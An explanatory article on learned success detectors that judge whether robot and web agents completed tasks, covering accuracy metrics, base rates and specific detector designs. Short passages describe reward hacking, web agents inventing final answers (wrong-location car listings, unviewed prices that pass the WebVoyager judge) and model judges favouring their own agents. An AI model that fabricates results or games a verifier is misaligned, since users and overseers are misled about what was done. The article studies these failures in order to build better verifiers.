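# Learned success detectors for robots, web agents and computer-use agents

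## What is a learned success detector, and how is its accuracy measured?

A learned success detector is a machine-learning model that predicts whether an AI agent completed its task. Its inputs are a text description of the task and a record of the attempt, such as camera frames from a robot or screenshots from a web browser. Engineers build them because agents make more attempts than people can review; one robot-learning experiment can produce thousands.

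It can be hard to tell from camera images or web pages whether a task was done correctly. If a robot arm has to insert a peg into a hole, someone standing next to it could check by tugging at the peg, but a camera that frames the whole table gives much less evidence. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) describes a peg that stops just short of insertion as an ordinary failure that is easy to miss. If a web agent (software that operates a browser) has to order a particular item from an online shop, the shop's database would show whether it did, but an outsider has only the pages that the browser displayed. A confirmation page is good evidence that the shop accepted an order, but weaker evidence that it accepted the right one. The agent may have picked the wrong size or added a warranty that the user never wanted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset,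 Sharma and colleagues, 2026) counts an unwanted warranty as a failure even if the product itself is correct.

### The detector as a function

An agent is a system that takes actions in some environment in order to reach a goal. Its policy is the part that chooses the next action, usually a neural network. A trajectory is the record of one attempt, with observations and actions in order. In the notation of Rosset and colleagues, a trajectory of T steps is

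τ = (s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, …, a_T, s_T)

where each s is a screenshot and each a is an action such as a click or a keystroke. Work on robots often drops the actions: *I-FailSense* (2025) treats a trajectory as the sequence of camera observations alone. The physical state of the arm and the peg is not in the record, except as far as the cameras happen to show it.

A success detector is then a function of a goal g and a trajectory:

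V(g, τ) → {0, 1}

with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Many detectors return a probability of success instead. Chen (2026), in *RoboJev*, describes one that takes the instruction and ten frames of a robot's attempt and outputs a probability in a single pass. Whoever uses it has to choose a threshold above which the attempt counts as a success. A higher threshold lets fewer failures through and rejects more real successes, so a detector of this kind has a different pair of error rates at every threshold. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 90% of the attempts that receive 0.9 really succeeded.

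It helps to use separate symbols for the detector's output and the fact it estimates. *E-valuator* (2025), a method for monitoring agents while they run, uses S for the score the detector produces after each step and Y, equal to 0 or 1, for whether the finished attempt was correct. All the accuracy measures below compare some version of S with some version of Y.

Most current detectors are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images or video plus text and answer in text. In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), Du, Konyushkova and colleagues showed a VLM a short clip, asked whether the robot had successfully done the task, and trained it on human labels to answer yes or no. Much later work takes a similar form. Papers also call these detectors verifiers, judges, evaluators or outcome reward models. Some return more than a verdict, such as a process score for how well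 the agent carried out the steps within its control. An agent that finds the right product and then meets a login wall can get a full process score, but the outcome is still labeled a failure because the user didn't get the product.

### Executable checks, and where they run out

The main alternative to a learned detector is an executable check, a program that reads files, databases or simulator state to determine whether the task succeeded. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, pairs its tasks with scripts that retrieve and test files and settings. For a shopping task in the benchmark *OS-Omni* (2026), the check queries the shop program's local interface until the state stops changing, then inspects the session, cart and order. These checks usually accept any sequence of clicks that leaves the machine in the target state.

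In a simulator, a program can use the stored coordinates of every object to check whether a peg is in a hole, but a laboratory bench provides no such coordinates. An engineer can add sensors or hand-code a rule for one set-up, but *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) describes such hand-crafted objectives as brittle and slow to tune, and labelling by people as the usual but expensive substitute. Du and colleagues identify two difficulties. The program has to recover the arrangement of objects from pixels, and even with perfect perception, people may not agree on what counts as success.

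On live websites, the main obstacle to checking success directly is that outside test programs usually can't read the site's database, where a shop, for example, records its orders. Live sites also change their content and block automated visitors, which is why *WebArena* (2023) runs its tasks on self-hosted sites. During training, an agent that learns by trial and error on a real shop would also place real orders that are hard to undo. The training system in *Fara-1.5* (2026) compares the database before and after the attempt for tasks that change data on synthetic websites, and relies on a learned detector on live websites, where it has no ground truth. The database comparison also uses a language model to decide whether the changes match the task and include nothing else, so the two approaches are less distinct than their definitions suggest.

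Checks can be hard to write even with full access to the machine. *OS-MAP* (2025), another computer-use benchmark, reports that its checks required substantial reverse engineering of applications and operating systems. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) explains that it uses a model as evaluator because dedicated checks become hard to write and validate when correctness depends on content or presentation. For example, a program can easily confirm that a PDF exists, but it is harder to code a check that the PDF faithfully reproduces the source document.

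Executable checks can also be wrong. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) had a coding model rebuild 149 websites and write tasks with matching checks. Human annotators examined a small sample and found that the checks judged completion correctly in 76% of cases. The most common fault was that resetting a site's database did not always restore the same data, so the stored answer no longer matched the data. Chae and colleagues found that rerunning the validation programs reliably exposed such errors. This is an advantage over a neural network, because someone can read the program, find the fault and fix it.

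### What people do with a verdict

An agent can use the detector's verdict to decide whether to stop or try again. A training algorithm can use the verdict as a reward, which risks reward hacking, where the policy learns to earn the reward without doing the task. Developers can keep only the attempts judged successful as examples for later training. They can also compare two agents by the share of attempts that the detector passes. Navasardyan and colleagues observe that, in all four uses, people typically treat the verdict as though it were ground truth.

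### Counting the errors

To measure a detector's accuracy, researchers run it on attempts whose outcomes they know, or believe they know, and cross-tabulate its verdicts against those outcomes. With success as the positive class, the resulting table (a confusion matrix) has four cells.

| | Attempt really succeeded | Attempt really failed |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict "success" | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
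| Verdict "failure" | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

Papers on failure detection sometimes make failure the positive class, and then the names swap. It is worth checking before comparing numbers across papers.

Two error rates describe the detector itself:

- False positive rate = FP / (FP + TN), the share of failed attempts that the detector passes.
- False negative rate = FN / (FN + TP), the share of successful attempts that it rejects.

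Precision answers the question that a user of the verdict actually has, namely how often "success" is right:

- Precision = TP / (TP + FP).

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. A detector that labels 85% of the successes and 85% of the failures correctly has an accuracy of 85%. It labels 170 of the 200 successes as successes, but also 120 of the 800 failures. Its precision, the share of its "success" verdicts that are correct, is therefore 170 out of 290, or about 59%. Estimating the agent's success rate from these verdicts would give 29% instead of the true 20%.

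Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, has a well-known weakness. A useless detector that answers "failure" to everything would score 80% on these 1,000 attempts. Two measures guard against that. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures:

- Balanced accuracy = ½ × [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)].

The useless detector classifies 100% of failures and 0% of successes correctly, so it scores 0.5, the same as guessing. The detector in the example scores 0.85.

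Cohen's kappa comes from the study of agreement between human raters, and it treats the detector as one more rater:

- κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share two raters would reach by chance, given how often each answers "success". In the example, p_o is 0.85. The detector outputs "success" 29% of the time and the true label is "success" 20% of the time, so p_e = 0.29 × 0.20 + 0.71 × 0.80 = 0.626, and κ is about 0.60. κ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement, and the detector that always outputs "failure" scores exactly 0.

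### The base rate

The base rate is the share of attempts that truly succeed. It belongs to the agent and its tasks, and the detector has no control over it. Writing b for the base rate, TPR for the share of successes that the detector recognises and FPR for its false positive rate:

Precision = (TPR × b) / (TPR × b + FPR × (1 − b))

The next table keeps the example detector fixed, at 85% and 15%, and changes only the agent.

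| True success rate | Right "success" verdicts per 1,000 attempts | Wrong "success" verdicts per 1,000 attempts | Precision | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 17 | 147 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 85 | 135 | 39% | 0.46 | 0.85 |
| 20% | 170 | 120 | 59% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 425 | 75 | 85% | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| 80% | 680 | 30 | 96% | 0.60 | 0.85 |

Even though the detector's balanced accuracy looks respectable, nine in ten of its "success" verdicts are false when the agent almost never succeeds. When the agent is strong, the "failure" verdicts are the less reliable ones. At a true success rate of 80%, the detector issues 290 "failure" verdicts per 1,000 attempts, and 120 of them are wrong.

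For weak agents on hard tasks, a detector's precision depends far more on its false positive rate than on its overall accuracy. In the earlier example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time, the formula gives a precision of 59%. Eliminating every false negative while leaving the false positive rate at 15% raises precision only to 62.5%. Cutting the false positive rate to about 2.4% raises it to 90%, even if the false negatives remain.

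Comparisons across test sets can go wrong for the same reason. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024), a paper on classifiers in chemistry, gives a constructed example with two test sets, one with 60% positives and the other with 90%. The classifier did worse on both classes in the second set, but its accuracy, precision and kappa all rose. Balanced accuracy fell because it depends only on the two error rates. This is a good reason to prefer balanced accuracy for comparing detectors. To decide whether to trust a particular verdict, though, a user needs both error rates and at least a rough idea of the base rate.

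The table assumes that the detector's error rates stay the same when the agent changes, but they may not. A better agent probably fails in subtler ways, such as leaving the peg a millimetre short instead of dropping it on the floor, and those failures are harder to detect. Error rates measured on one agent's attempts are therefore only an initial estimate of the error rates on another's.

Every formula above assumes that the true outcome is known, but in practice the labels often come from people watching the same recordings, and people make mistakes. Suppose raters mislabel 5% of the 1,000 attempts in the example, at random. They now mark 230 attempts as successes, 40 of which are really failures. The detector correctly rejects most of those 40, but these rejections count as errors. Its measured recognition of successes drops from 85% to about 73%, and its balanced accuracy from 0.85 to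 about 0.78, although the detector has not changed. Random label errors usually lower the scores like this. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, warns that errors shared by the labels and the classifier can raise them instead. For example, a rater who labels peg insertions from the same distant camera as the detector may well misjudge the same attempts, and each shared mistake then counts as a correct verdict.

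## How do detectors judge a robot's attempt from camera frames?

The most direct way to build a success detector for a robot is to train an image classifier for one task. A robotics team at DeepMind trained six such classifiers, one per task, for an arm that inserts and removes gears. Each classifier takes a single camera frame and outputs a probability of success. Du and colleagues used these classifiers as a baseline and measured balanced accuracies of 97% to 99%. But a classifier for "insert the large gear" can't judge whether a towel is folded, so a robot that does hundreds of tasks would need hundreds of labelled datasets. Later detectors take a sentence describing the task as input, which lets one model judge many tasks.

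### Comparing an image with a sentence

Early detectors of this kind used CLIP, a 2021 model that consists of two neural networks. One turns an image into a vector (its embedding), and the other turns a text into a vector of the same length. CLIP learns from images with captions: training moves each image's vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from the others. The closeness of an image o to a task description g is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

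sim(o, g) = f(o) · h(g) / (‖f(o)‖ ‖h(g)‖)

where f is the image network and h the text network.

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used this number as the reward for training a simulated humanoid, with prompts such as "a humanoid robot kneeling". One author then watched 100 attempts per task and counted each as successful if the robot held the pose for at least half the time. Every attempt succeeded on five of the eight tasks, 64% succeeded for hands on hips, and none succeeded for standing on one leg or crossed arms. They improved the reward by adding a second text for the neutral state ("a humanoid robot") and moving the image's vector towards the line between the two texts, which removes some of what the image contains besides the pose.

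This training set-up only needs higher numbers for better frames. A verdict needs a cut-off as well, and a cosine of 0.27 means little by itself. Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, got around this by comparing the goal with other tasks that are possible in the same environment:

p(g | o) = exp(sim(o, g) / T) / Σ exp(sim(o, g′) / T)

The sum runs over the goal and the alternatives, and the temperature T sets how much small differences in similarity matter. The attempt ends and counts as a success once p exceeds a threshold β.

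The probability depends heavily on which alternatives are on the list. Suppose a frame has a similarity of 0.30 to "the red cup is on the shelf", and of 0.27 and 0.25 to two other descriptions. With T = 0.01, p is about 0.95. If the list also includes "the blue cup is on the shelf", and this scores 0.30 too because CLIP's vectors barely separate the two sentences, p falls to 0.49 for the same picture. A detector with β = 0.9 then switches its verdict from success to failure. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about outcome detectors in general in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods. They say a detector can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover.

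Results also depend on how the task is worded. On a task of opening phone apps, Baumli and colleagues got better results from "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" than from "Open [TASK]", probably because captions usually describe pictures rather than give instructions. A single frame also can't show whether the robot opened the drawer or found it open. *Language Reward Modulation for Pretraining Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a variant that addresses this by scoring how well the change since the first image matches the difference between an instruction and its opposite, such as opening and closing a microwave.

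### Asking a question about a clip

Du and colleagues asked Flamingo, a VLM with 3 billion parameters, whether the robot had succeeded, instead of using a similarity score. They call the method SuccessVQA, after visual question answering, the task of answering written questions about images.

To label the training data, human raters watch each recorded attempt, decide whether it succeeded, and mark the first frame in which the task is done. If they disagree, the majority decides, and the median of the marked frames becomes the "point of success". Every later frame also counts as successful unless the robot undoes the task, for example by pulling out a gear it had inserted.

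The next step cuts the recording into non-overlapping clips of 211 frames, about seven seconds at 30 frames per second. Keeping one frame per second leaves eight frames, the clip length used in Flamingo's original training. Each clip is paired with a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the medium gear?" The correct answer is "yes" if the clip ends in successful frames and "no" otherwise, so the early part of a successful attempt also supplies negative examples. Fine-tuning updates the layers that process images and connect them to the text, while the language layers stay frozen.

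This gives a verdict per clip, and the user wants one per episode. Du and colleagues used two rules:

- If the final arrangement of objects defines success, as with the gears, only the first and last clips count. The episode is a success if the first clip gets "no" and the last gets "yes". A gear that was already in place at the start therefore earns nothing.
- If a behaviour defines success, as in a simulated house where agents follow spoken-style instructions, one "yes" anywhere makes the episode a success.

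The second rule gets riskier as episodes get longer. If a detector wrongly passes 2% of clips and its errors are independent, a failed episode of ten clips has an 18% chance of passing.

In the simulated house, Du and colleagues compared Flamingo with a network designed for that environment, training both on about 547,000 recorded attempts. On new attempts at familiar tasks, Flamingo reached a balanced accuracy of 83.4% and the custom network 80.6%. With new agents doing familiar tasks, Flamingo scored 85.0% and the custom network 85.4%. Human raters, who sometimes disagree with each other, score about 88%. The hardest test used tasks with words absent from training, such as "hit the candle using the pillow". Flamingo fell to 59.3% and the custom network to 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. Du and colleagues see some semantic understanding in Flamingo's result, which seems fair, but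 a detector at 59% is of very little practical use.

The evidence on changed visuals is much stronger. All the training video for the gear tasks came from one camera at the front of the basket. Du and colleagues tested on video from a back camera, and separately on scenes with extra pegs and a board in the basket. The table gives balanced accuracy in percent.

| Detector and test | Insert small | Insert medium | Insert large | Remove small | Remove medium | Remove large |
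|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six classifiers, familiar scenes | 98.0 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 98.4 |
| Flamingo, familiar scenes | 96.0 | 94.4 | 95.0 | 82.1 | 83.4 | 87.2 |
| Six classifiers, back camera | 78.0 | 53.1 | 50.9 | 85.8 | 53.8 | 72.8 |
| Flamingo, back camera | 91.0 | 89.8 | 89.7 | 76.7 | 75.9 | 79.4 |
| Six classifiers, extra objects | 88.8 | 85.0 | 71.8 | 93.6 | 93.8 | 92.4 |
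| Flamingo, extra objects | 96.1 | 95.6 | 90.6 | 82.4 | 83.6 | 84.7 |

With the back camera, three of the six classifiers fell almost to chance, while Flamingo lost less than eight points on every task. Extra objects hardly affected Flamingo. It was consistently weak on removal, which Du and colleagues attribute to having five times more training data for insertion. The "familiar scenes" test set includes all the training episodes and only 2,076 new ones, so the scores in those two rows are probably too high, and some of the classifiers' apparent loss may come from memorised training frames.

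The last test used Ego4D, a collection of videos that people recorded with head-worn cameras while cooking, cleaning or gardening. Annotators had marked when an object changes state, and Du and colleagues treated that moment as success and the frames before it as failures. Fine-tuned Flamingo reached 99% on its training clips and 62% on clips from unseen videos. Without fine-tuning, it scored 50%, or 52% with four worked examples in the prompt. In 2023, then, this method hardly worked unless the training data covered roughly the right tasks.

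### Scoring progress instead of success

A yes-or-no answer doesn't distinguish a robot that nearly finished from one that never moved. Several later models estimate how much of the task is complete, and the user decides from that estimate whether the attempt succeeded.

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes GVL, a method that estimates a robot's progress without any additional training. GVL gives Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro 30 frames of an attempt and asks for a completion percentage for each. When the frames are in their natural order, the model tends to output steadily rising numbers whatever the video shows. GVL therefore shuffles the frames and identifies only the first one, so the percentages have to come from the content of each image.

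Ma and colleagues reduce the 30 percentages to one number, the rank correlation between the predicted percentages and the true order of the frames. They call this value-order correlation (VOC). VOC is 1 if the percentages rise in exactly the order the frames were recorded, and near 0 if there is no relation. They count the attempt as a success if VOC is at least 0.5. They expect failed attempts to score lower because these are full of repeated and aimless movements, whose frames are hard to put back in order.

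That may be true of many failures, but VOC ignores how high the percentages get. An attempt whose percentages climb steadily to 60% and stop there has a VOC of 1, so a peg that stops just short of its hole would pass easily. If the percentages rise for 29 frames and the robot drops the object in the 30th, which gets the lowest percentage of all, VOC is still 0.81.

Ma and colleagues tested GVL on six simulated two-armed tasks, with a policy that succeeded about half the time. GVL classified 71% of attempts correctly, or 75% with one example in the prompt. Asking the VLM directly whether the task had succeeded gave 62%. For the direct question, their table lists a precision (the share of "success" verdicts that are right) of 0.33 and a recall (the share of real successes recognised) of 0.73, but the two columns are probably swapped. If half the attempts succeed, an accuracy of 62% fits a precision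 of 0.73 and a recall of 0.33, but not the reverse. A swap would also fit the paper's remark that the model tended to answer "failure". If the columns are swapped, GVL with one example recognises 85% of successes, and 70% of its "success" verdicts are right.

GVL needs no negative examples because it has no training step. Models trained on robot data need many, but robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations. The next two models differ mainly in how they get negative examples.

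RoboReward, by Lee and colleagues, takes a video and an instruction and outputs a grade from 1 to 5 for the state at the end. A 5 means that the final state meets every requirement, a 4 that it misses one minor requirement, and a 1 that nothing relevant to the goal has changed. It gets failures from three places:

- New instructions for old videos. One model describes a successful video, others propose tasks at which the same video would fail or only partly succeed, and a final check discards bad proposals. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot becomes a failed attempt at "clean the pot on the stove".
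- Successful videos that end early, so that the task is still unfinished.
- Real failures from RoboArena, a project in which people grade robot policies on tasks they choose themselves.

Lee and colleagues fine-tuned two sizes of the open model Qwen3-VL on about 45,000 graded examples. On their benchmark, the larger, 8-billion-parameter model was off by 0.665 grades on average, compared with 0.691 for OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and 0.892 for Qwen3-VL before fine-tuning. When they trained the smaller model without the artificial failures, its average error rose from 0.845 to 1.450.

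The evidence for artificial failures is weaker than it looks, because most of the benchmark comes from the same pipeline that produced them. People checked every test example, but outside RoboArena all the failures are relabelled or shortened successes. On RoboArena, where the failures are real, the model did no better with the artificial failures than without them (0.806 and 0.797).

The natural way to turn the grade into a verdict is to accept only a 5. Accepting a 4 as well would pass attempts with one minor fault, which could easily include a slightly misplaced object. The average error is a poor measure of how well either rule works, because confusing a 4 with a 5 adds as much to it as confusing a 1 with a 2.

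*Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains a model of the same name on more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. For every frame, the model estimates progress from 0 to 1 and, separately, the probability that the task is complete. Given two videos, it also predicts which one better carries out the instruction. The model judges success by applying a threshold to the success probability, so nobody has to decide what level of progress counts as done. In robot trials, the success output automatically ended attempts and moved the robot on to the next stage of a longer task.

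Robometer is trained to compare videos because failures are hard to grade. In a good demonstration, progress can be labeled as rising in equal steps from 0 to 1, but nobody knows the right number for each frame of a failed attempt. A success is clearly better than a failure at the same task, so the training pairs failed attempts with successful ones. It also pairs videos of different tasks under one instruction, with zero progress for the video that doesn't match, and pairs normal videos with copies that run partly backwards, as if the robot were undoing its work. All training videos have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue to quality.

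To test whether comparisons help, Liang and colleagues recorded new attempts at three institutions. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one, to measure how well the model's final scores ranked failed, partly successful and successful attempts. Training on progress alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised it to 0.54, and including real failed attempts in the comparisons raised it to 0.64. The correlation between predicted progress and time in successful videos barely changed across the three versions (0.93, 0.95 and 0.94). A model can therefore track progress through a successful attempt almost perfectly and still be poor at telling success from failure.

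Instructions that don't match the video remain difficult even for models trained on them. When Liang and colleagues used RoboReward's grades to detect success on a real robot, RoboReward often gave the top grade when the robot picked up the wrong object.

### Reading the probability of the answer

A VLM produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token it computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", a program can read the two scores directly and ignore the written answer:

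p(yes) = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

The written answer is normally the token with the higher score, which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. Two attempts with probabilities of 0.55 and 0.99 therefore both get a "yes". A user who has the probabilities can choose a threshold that suits what the verdict is for. At 0.9, for example, only the second attempt passes.

*TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to open models without any robot training. The prompt states that the video shows a robot completing the task and asks whether the statement is true. The score is the log probability of the token "True". Chen and colleagues argue that GVL works badly on open models because these models are poor at writing consistent numbers, even when they process the video well. On 497 successful attempts, Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters reached a VOC of 0.32 using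 written percentages and 0.94 using the token probability.

The same experiments show why 0.5 can be a bad threshold. For 150 successful attempts with the correct instruction, the average log-probability of "True" was −1.68, equivalent to a probability of about 0.19. With instructions from other tasks, it was −5.04, equivalent to about 0.006. The two averages are far apart, but a threshold of 0.5 would have rejected many of the successes.

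For success detection, Chen and colleagues subtract the log-probability of "False" from that of "True" and measure how much this margin grows from the first three points in the video to the last three. They combine this with the margin between "Yes" and "No" for a direct question about the whole video. They tested the method on 279 attempts, 129 of them failures, and measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure and doesn't depend on any threshold. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 0.939 and a larger version 0.965. Robometer's success output scored 0.930, and GVL on the smaller model 0.728. The smaller model, a general model with no training on success labels, did about as well as Robometer, since a gap of 0.009 on 279 attempts is too small to rank one above the other.

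The token method can lose substantial accuracy because of details that should not matter, such as the choice of answer word or the standard formatting that marks a message as part of a chat. Google's interface imposes chat formatting, and with Gemini 2.5 Pro the token method did worse than written percentages, with a value-order correlation (VOC) of 0.43 against 0.57.

Fine-tuned detectors can use the same readout. Chen's RoboJev, for example, calibrates its probabilities by adding a constant to each score and dividing by a temperature. Neither step changes how the attempts rank by score, so calibration does not separate successes from failures any better.

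### Frames, cameras and training

Whatever the output, the builder has to decide how much of the attempt to show the model. The last frame alone takes little compute to process and is often enough for a task like "put the cup on the shelf", but it can't show whether the robot removed a gear or the gear was never there. On labs and robots outside its training data, RoboJev's AUC was 0.776 with the final frame alone and 0.890 with its usual ten frames plus the last frame from any other cameras. Ten frames spread evenly over a one-minute attempt are still almost seven seconds apart, so they can miss a robot dropping an object and picking it up again.

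Most of these detectors use one camera, and a bad angle can make their judgments unreliable. Ma and colleagues found that GVL's view from above lacked the resolution to show progress in opening a drawer or removing gears. Its average VOC was also close to zero on DROID, a large set of household robot recordings, where many of the low-scoring videos had poor angles or hid the arm or the objects. More views should help, but cameras differ from lab to lab, and each view adds images to process. As a compromise, RoboJev samples frames throughout the attempt from the main camera and takes only the final frame from the others.

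A detector can be built by prompting a general model or by fine-tuning one. In 2023 fine-tuning was practically necessary, since Flamingo performed at chance without it. Prompted models are now good enough to compete, and fine-tuning helps most clearly on robots and scenes like those in the training data. Researchers have also changed which layers they fine-tune. Du and colleagues updated the vision layers and froze the language layers, whereas RoboReward and RoboJev freeze the vision encoder and train the language side.

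Teams that fine-tune may get better results by starting from a model that already scores robot videos. Liang and colleagues used the same lightweight method to fine-tune Robometer and plain Qwen3-VL on 11,000 robot successes and failures. Robometer's ranking score rose from 0.44 to 0.79, while Qwen3-VL reached only 0.07. For a narrow task, a few hundred examples can provide much of the performance of a larger dataset. With 100 to 200 episodes per gear task, Flamingo scored 78% to 93% on insertion, compared with 94% to 96% on the full data.

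## How do detectors judge web and computer tasks from screenshots and page state?

A web agent leaves a fuller record than a robot does. Besides images, the record includes a log of clicks and keystrokes, often the text of each page, and usually the agent's final written answer. Any of these can mislead a detector, and the detectors below differ mainly in which parts they use and how much weight they give each one.

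### What the record contains

Screenshots are the most trustworthy part of the evidence because they come from the browser, not the agent, but they are incomplete. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, recorded six web agents. Two captured whole pages, while the other four captured only what was visible on the screen, so their screenshots miss a price further down the page unless the agent scrolled to it. Large screenshots also use up a model's input quickly, and Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, warn that shrinking them to fit can hide small but decisive details. In some failures, the screen looks right but the underlying files or settings are wrong, so *Interactive Reward Agent* (2026) lets the detector inspect the machine itself.

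Page text usually comes as an accessibility tree, the structured list of headings, buttons and fields that screen readers use. The tree can make small print readable, but it gets long and confusing for things like calendars. Some agents don't record it and some websites don't support it. Xue and colleagues leave it out for these reasons, and because the extra text makes each verdict slower and more expensive.

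The action log shows what the agent tried to do, which may not be what happened. A click on "Place order" looks the same in the log whether the shop accepted the order or rejected the form. Some logs name the button, while others give only the coordinates of the click, which are hard to interpret without the screenshot. A log may also include the agent's reasoning, as trajectories are defined to do in *CUARewardBench* (2025), and when an agent makes a mistake, its reasoning has often led to it.

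The agent's final answer is the least reliable part of the evidence a detector sees. Xue and colleagues describe an agent that was asked to find Nissan and Honda cars for sale near Kentwood, Michigan, and listed cars "near Kentwood" that were in Wisconsin and California. But a detector can't safely ignore the answer, because for many tasks the answer is what the user wanted. A human annotator working with Rosset and colleagues recalled an agent that found the right page of Brooklyn neighbourhood maps and extracted the names but never gave the user the list, a failure the screenshots don't show.

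### Judging from the last screenshot

In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents* (2024), Pan, Zhang and colleagues built two kinds of detector. Both use the user's instruction, the list of actions and, in most experiments, only the last screenshot. In the end-to-end design, a VLM such as OpenAI's GPT-4V receives all of this, writes out its reasoning and gives a verdict. In the caption-then-reason design, a small VLM describes the screenshot, and a language model that can't see images judges from the description.

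The description has to contain whatever the verdict depends on, and the open VLMs of the time described screenshots poorly. Pan and colleagues therefore fine-tuned one, Qwen-VL, on 1,263 screenshots with descriptions that GPT-4V drafted and people checked. They withheld the user's instruction from this model because, with the instruction, it was more likely to describe things that suited the task but weren't on the page.

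The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the reference.

| Detector | WebArena | Android |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, GPT-4V | 80.6 | 90.6 |
| End-to-end, Qwen-VL | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Captions, then GPT-4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Captions, then Mixtral | 74.4 | 92.9 |

On WebArena, the benchmark's own test programs provide the reference verdicts, and the agent completed only about 15% of the tasks. A detector that always answered "failure" would have scored about 85%, better than all four detectors, so these accuracy figures mean little. Pan and colleagues also examined samples of the errors. About half of those from the detectors that used GPT-4 or GPT-4V came from faulty reasoning, and about 30% came from tasks with unclear success criteria. In about 10% of the correct verdicts, the reasoning was wrong.

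Human judges assessed attempts at 120 Android phone tasks by three agents and by the human demonstrators of a standard dataset. They judged about 36% of the human demonstrations to be failures. Every detector except end-to-end Qwen-VL ranked the four sources in the same order as the judges. The dataset's usual metric, which counts how often an agent's next action matches the demonstrator's, reversed the order of one pair.

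Pan and colleagues then used the verdicts in Reflexion, a method in which an agent that gets a "failure" verdict writes down a possible reason for the failure and tries again. With GPT-4V as the detector, up to three rounds of this raised the WebArena agent's success rate from 15.6% to about 20%, a 29% relative gain. Captions plus Mixtral, which needs no commercial model, gave a 16% relative gain. A preliminary analysis suggested that false negatives did more harm than false positives, because a false negative makes the agent repeat a task it has already completed, and the repeat nearly always fails, while a false positive only prevents it from retrying a failed task.

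The other use was filtered behaviour cloning, which trains an agent to imitate only its own steps that the detector approves. For this, the detector judged every step of the attempt. People agreed with 43 of its labels on a sample of 50 steps.

| Tasks completed | iPhone (of 52) | Android (of 96) |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 8 | 15 |
| Trained on all its own steps | 11 | 18.9 |
| Trained on approved steps only | 14 | 26.0 |

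Pan and colleagues report a 75% improvement on iPhone. That is a gain of six tasks, and training without any detector already gained three. The Android figures are averages over three training runs and are better evidence that the filter helps.

### Adding the agent's answer

The detector in *WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024), designed for live websites, is also a single prompt to GPT-4V. The prompt contains the task, the agent's final answer and the last k screenshots, but no action log. On 300 attempts, agreement with human labels rose from 75.3% with one screenshot to 81.3% with three and 85.3% with all of them. Over the same range, Cohen's kappa rose from 0.51 to 0.70, about the level of agreement among the human raters before they discussed their labels.

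Pan and colleagues had seen no benefit from earlier screenshots in preliminary tests, and suspected that the models handled long inputs badly. Another possible reason is that their detector had the action log, which covers some of what the earlier screens would show. The WebVoyager agent also took at most 15 steps, so even the full set of screenshots was small.

The prompt has a serious weakness in how it treats the agent's answer. It instructs the model to go by the screenshots when the answer contradicts them, but to accept anything in the answer that no screenshot shows. An agent can therefore pass by inventing a price without opening the page, even though it would fail if it opened the page and misread the price. The prompt also forbids assumptions about anything the screenshots don't show, which is hard to reconcile with accepting unsupported answers.

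He et al. also found that models favoured agents built on themselves. They ran the agent on three different models and had each model judge all the results. Each judge gave its own agent the highest success rate. Claude 3 Opus gave its own agent 61.6%, while GPT-4V and GPT-4o gave the same attempts 52.8% and 55.4%, and both ranked that agent last.

Researchers still use the protocol, probably because they need to compare new results with old ones. For example, *Scaling Web Agent Training through Automatic Data Generation and Fine-grained Evaluation* (2026) gives GPT-4o the last 15 screenshots and the final answer.

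### Choosing which screenshots to read

By 2025, some agents produced far longer records, and OpenAI's Operator often left more than 100 screenshots per task. A detector that reads only the last screenshot misses most of what the agent did, while one that reads them all must find a few relevant details in a very long input. Xue and colleagues found that both kinds of detector agreed with people much less often as Operator's attempts got longer.

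Their own detector, WebJudge, works in three steps:

1. A model extracts the key points from the task description, such as the location and minimum rating for a restaurant search. It may not add requirements that the user didn't state.
2. The model describes each screenshot and scores its relevance to the task from 1 to 5. WebJudge keeps the screenshots that score at least 3.
3. The model gives a verdict based on the task, the key points, the selected screenshots and the full action log.

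Xue and colleagues left the agent's final answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents don't return one and because invented answers were a main cause of false positives in the WebVoyager detector. They also expect a model to favour itself less when it judges screenshots instead of model-written text, which is plausible, but they didn't test it. Using OpenAI's o4-mini, WebJudge agreed with human labels on 85.7% of attempts on average, compared with 78.7% for the WebVoyager detector.

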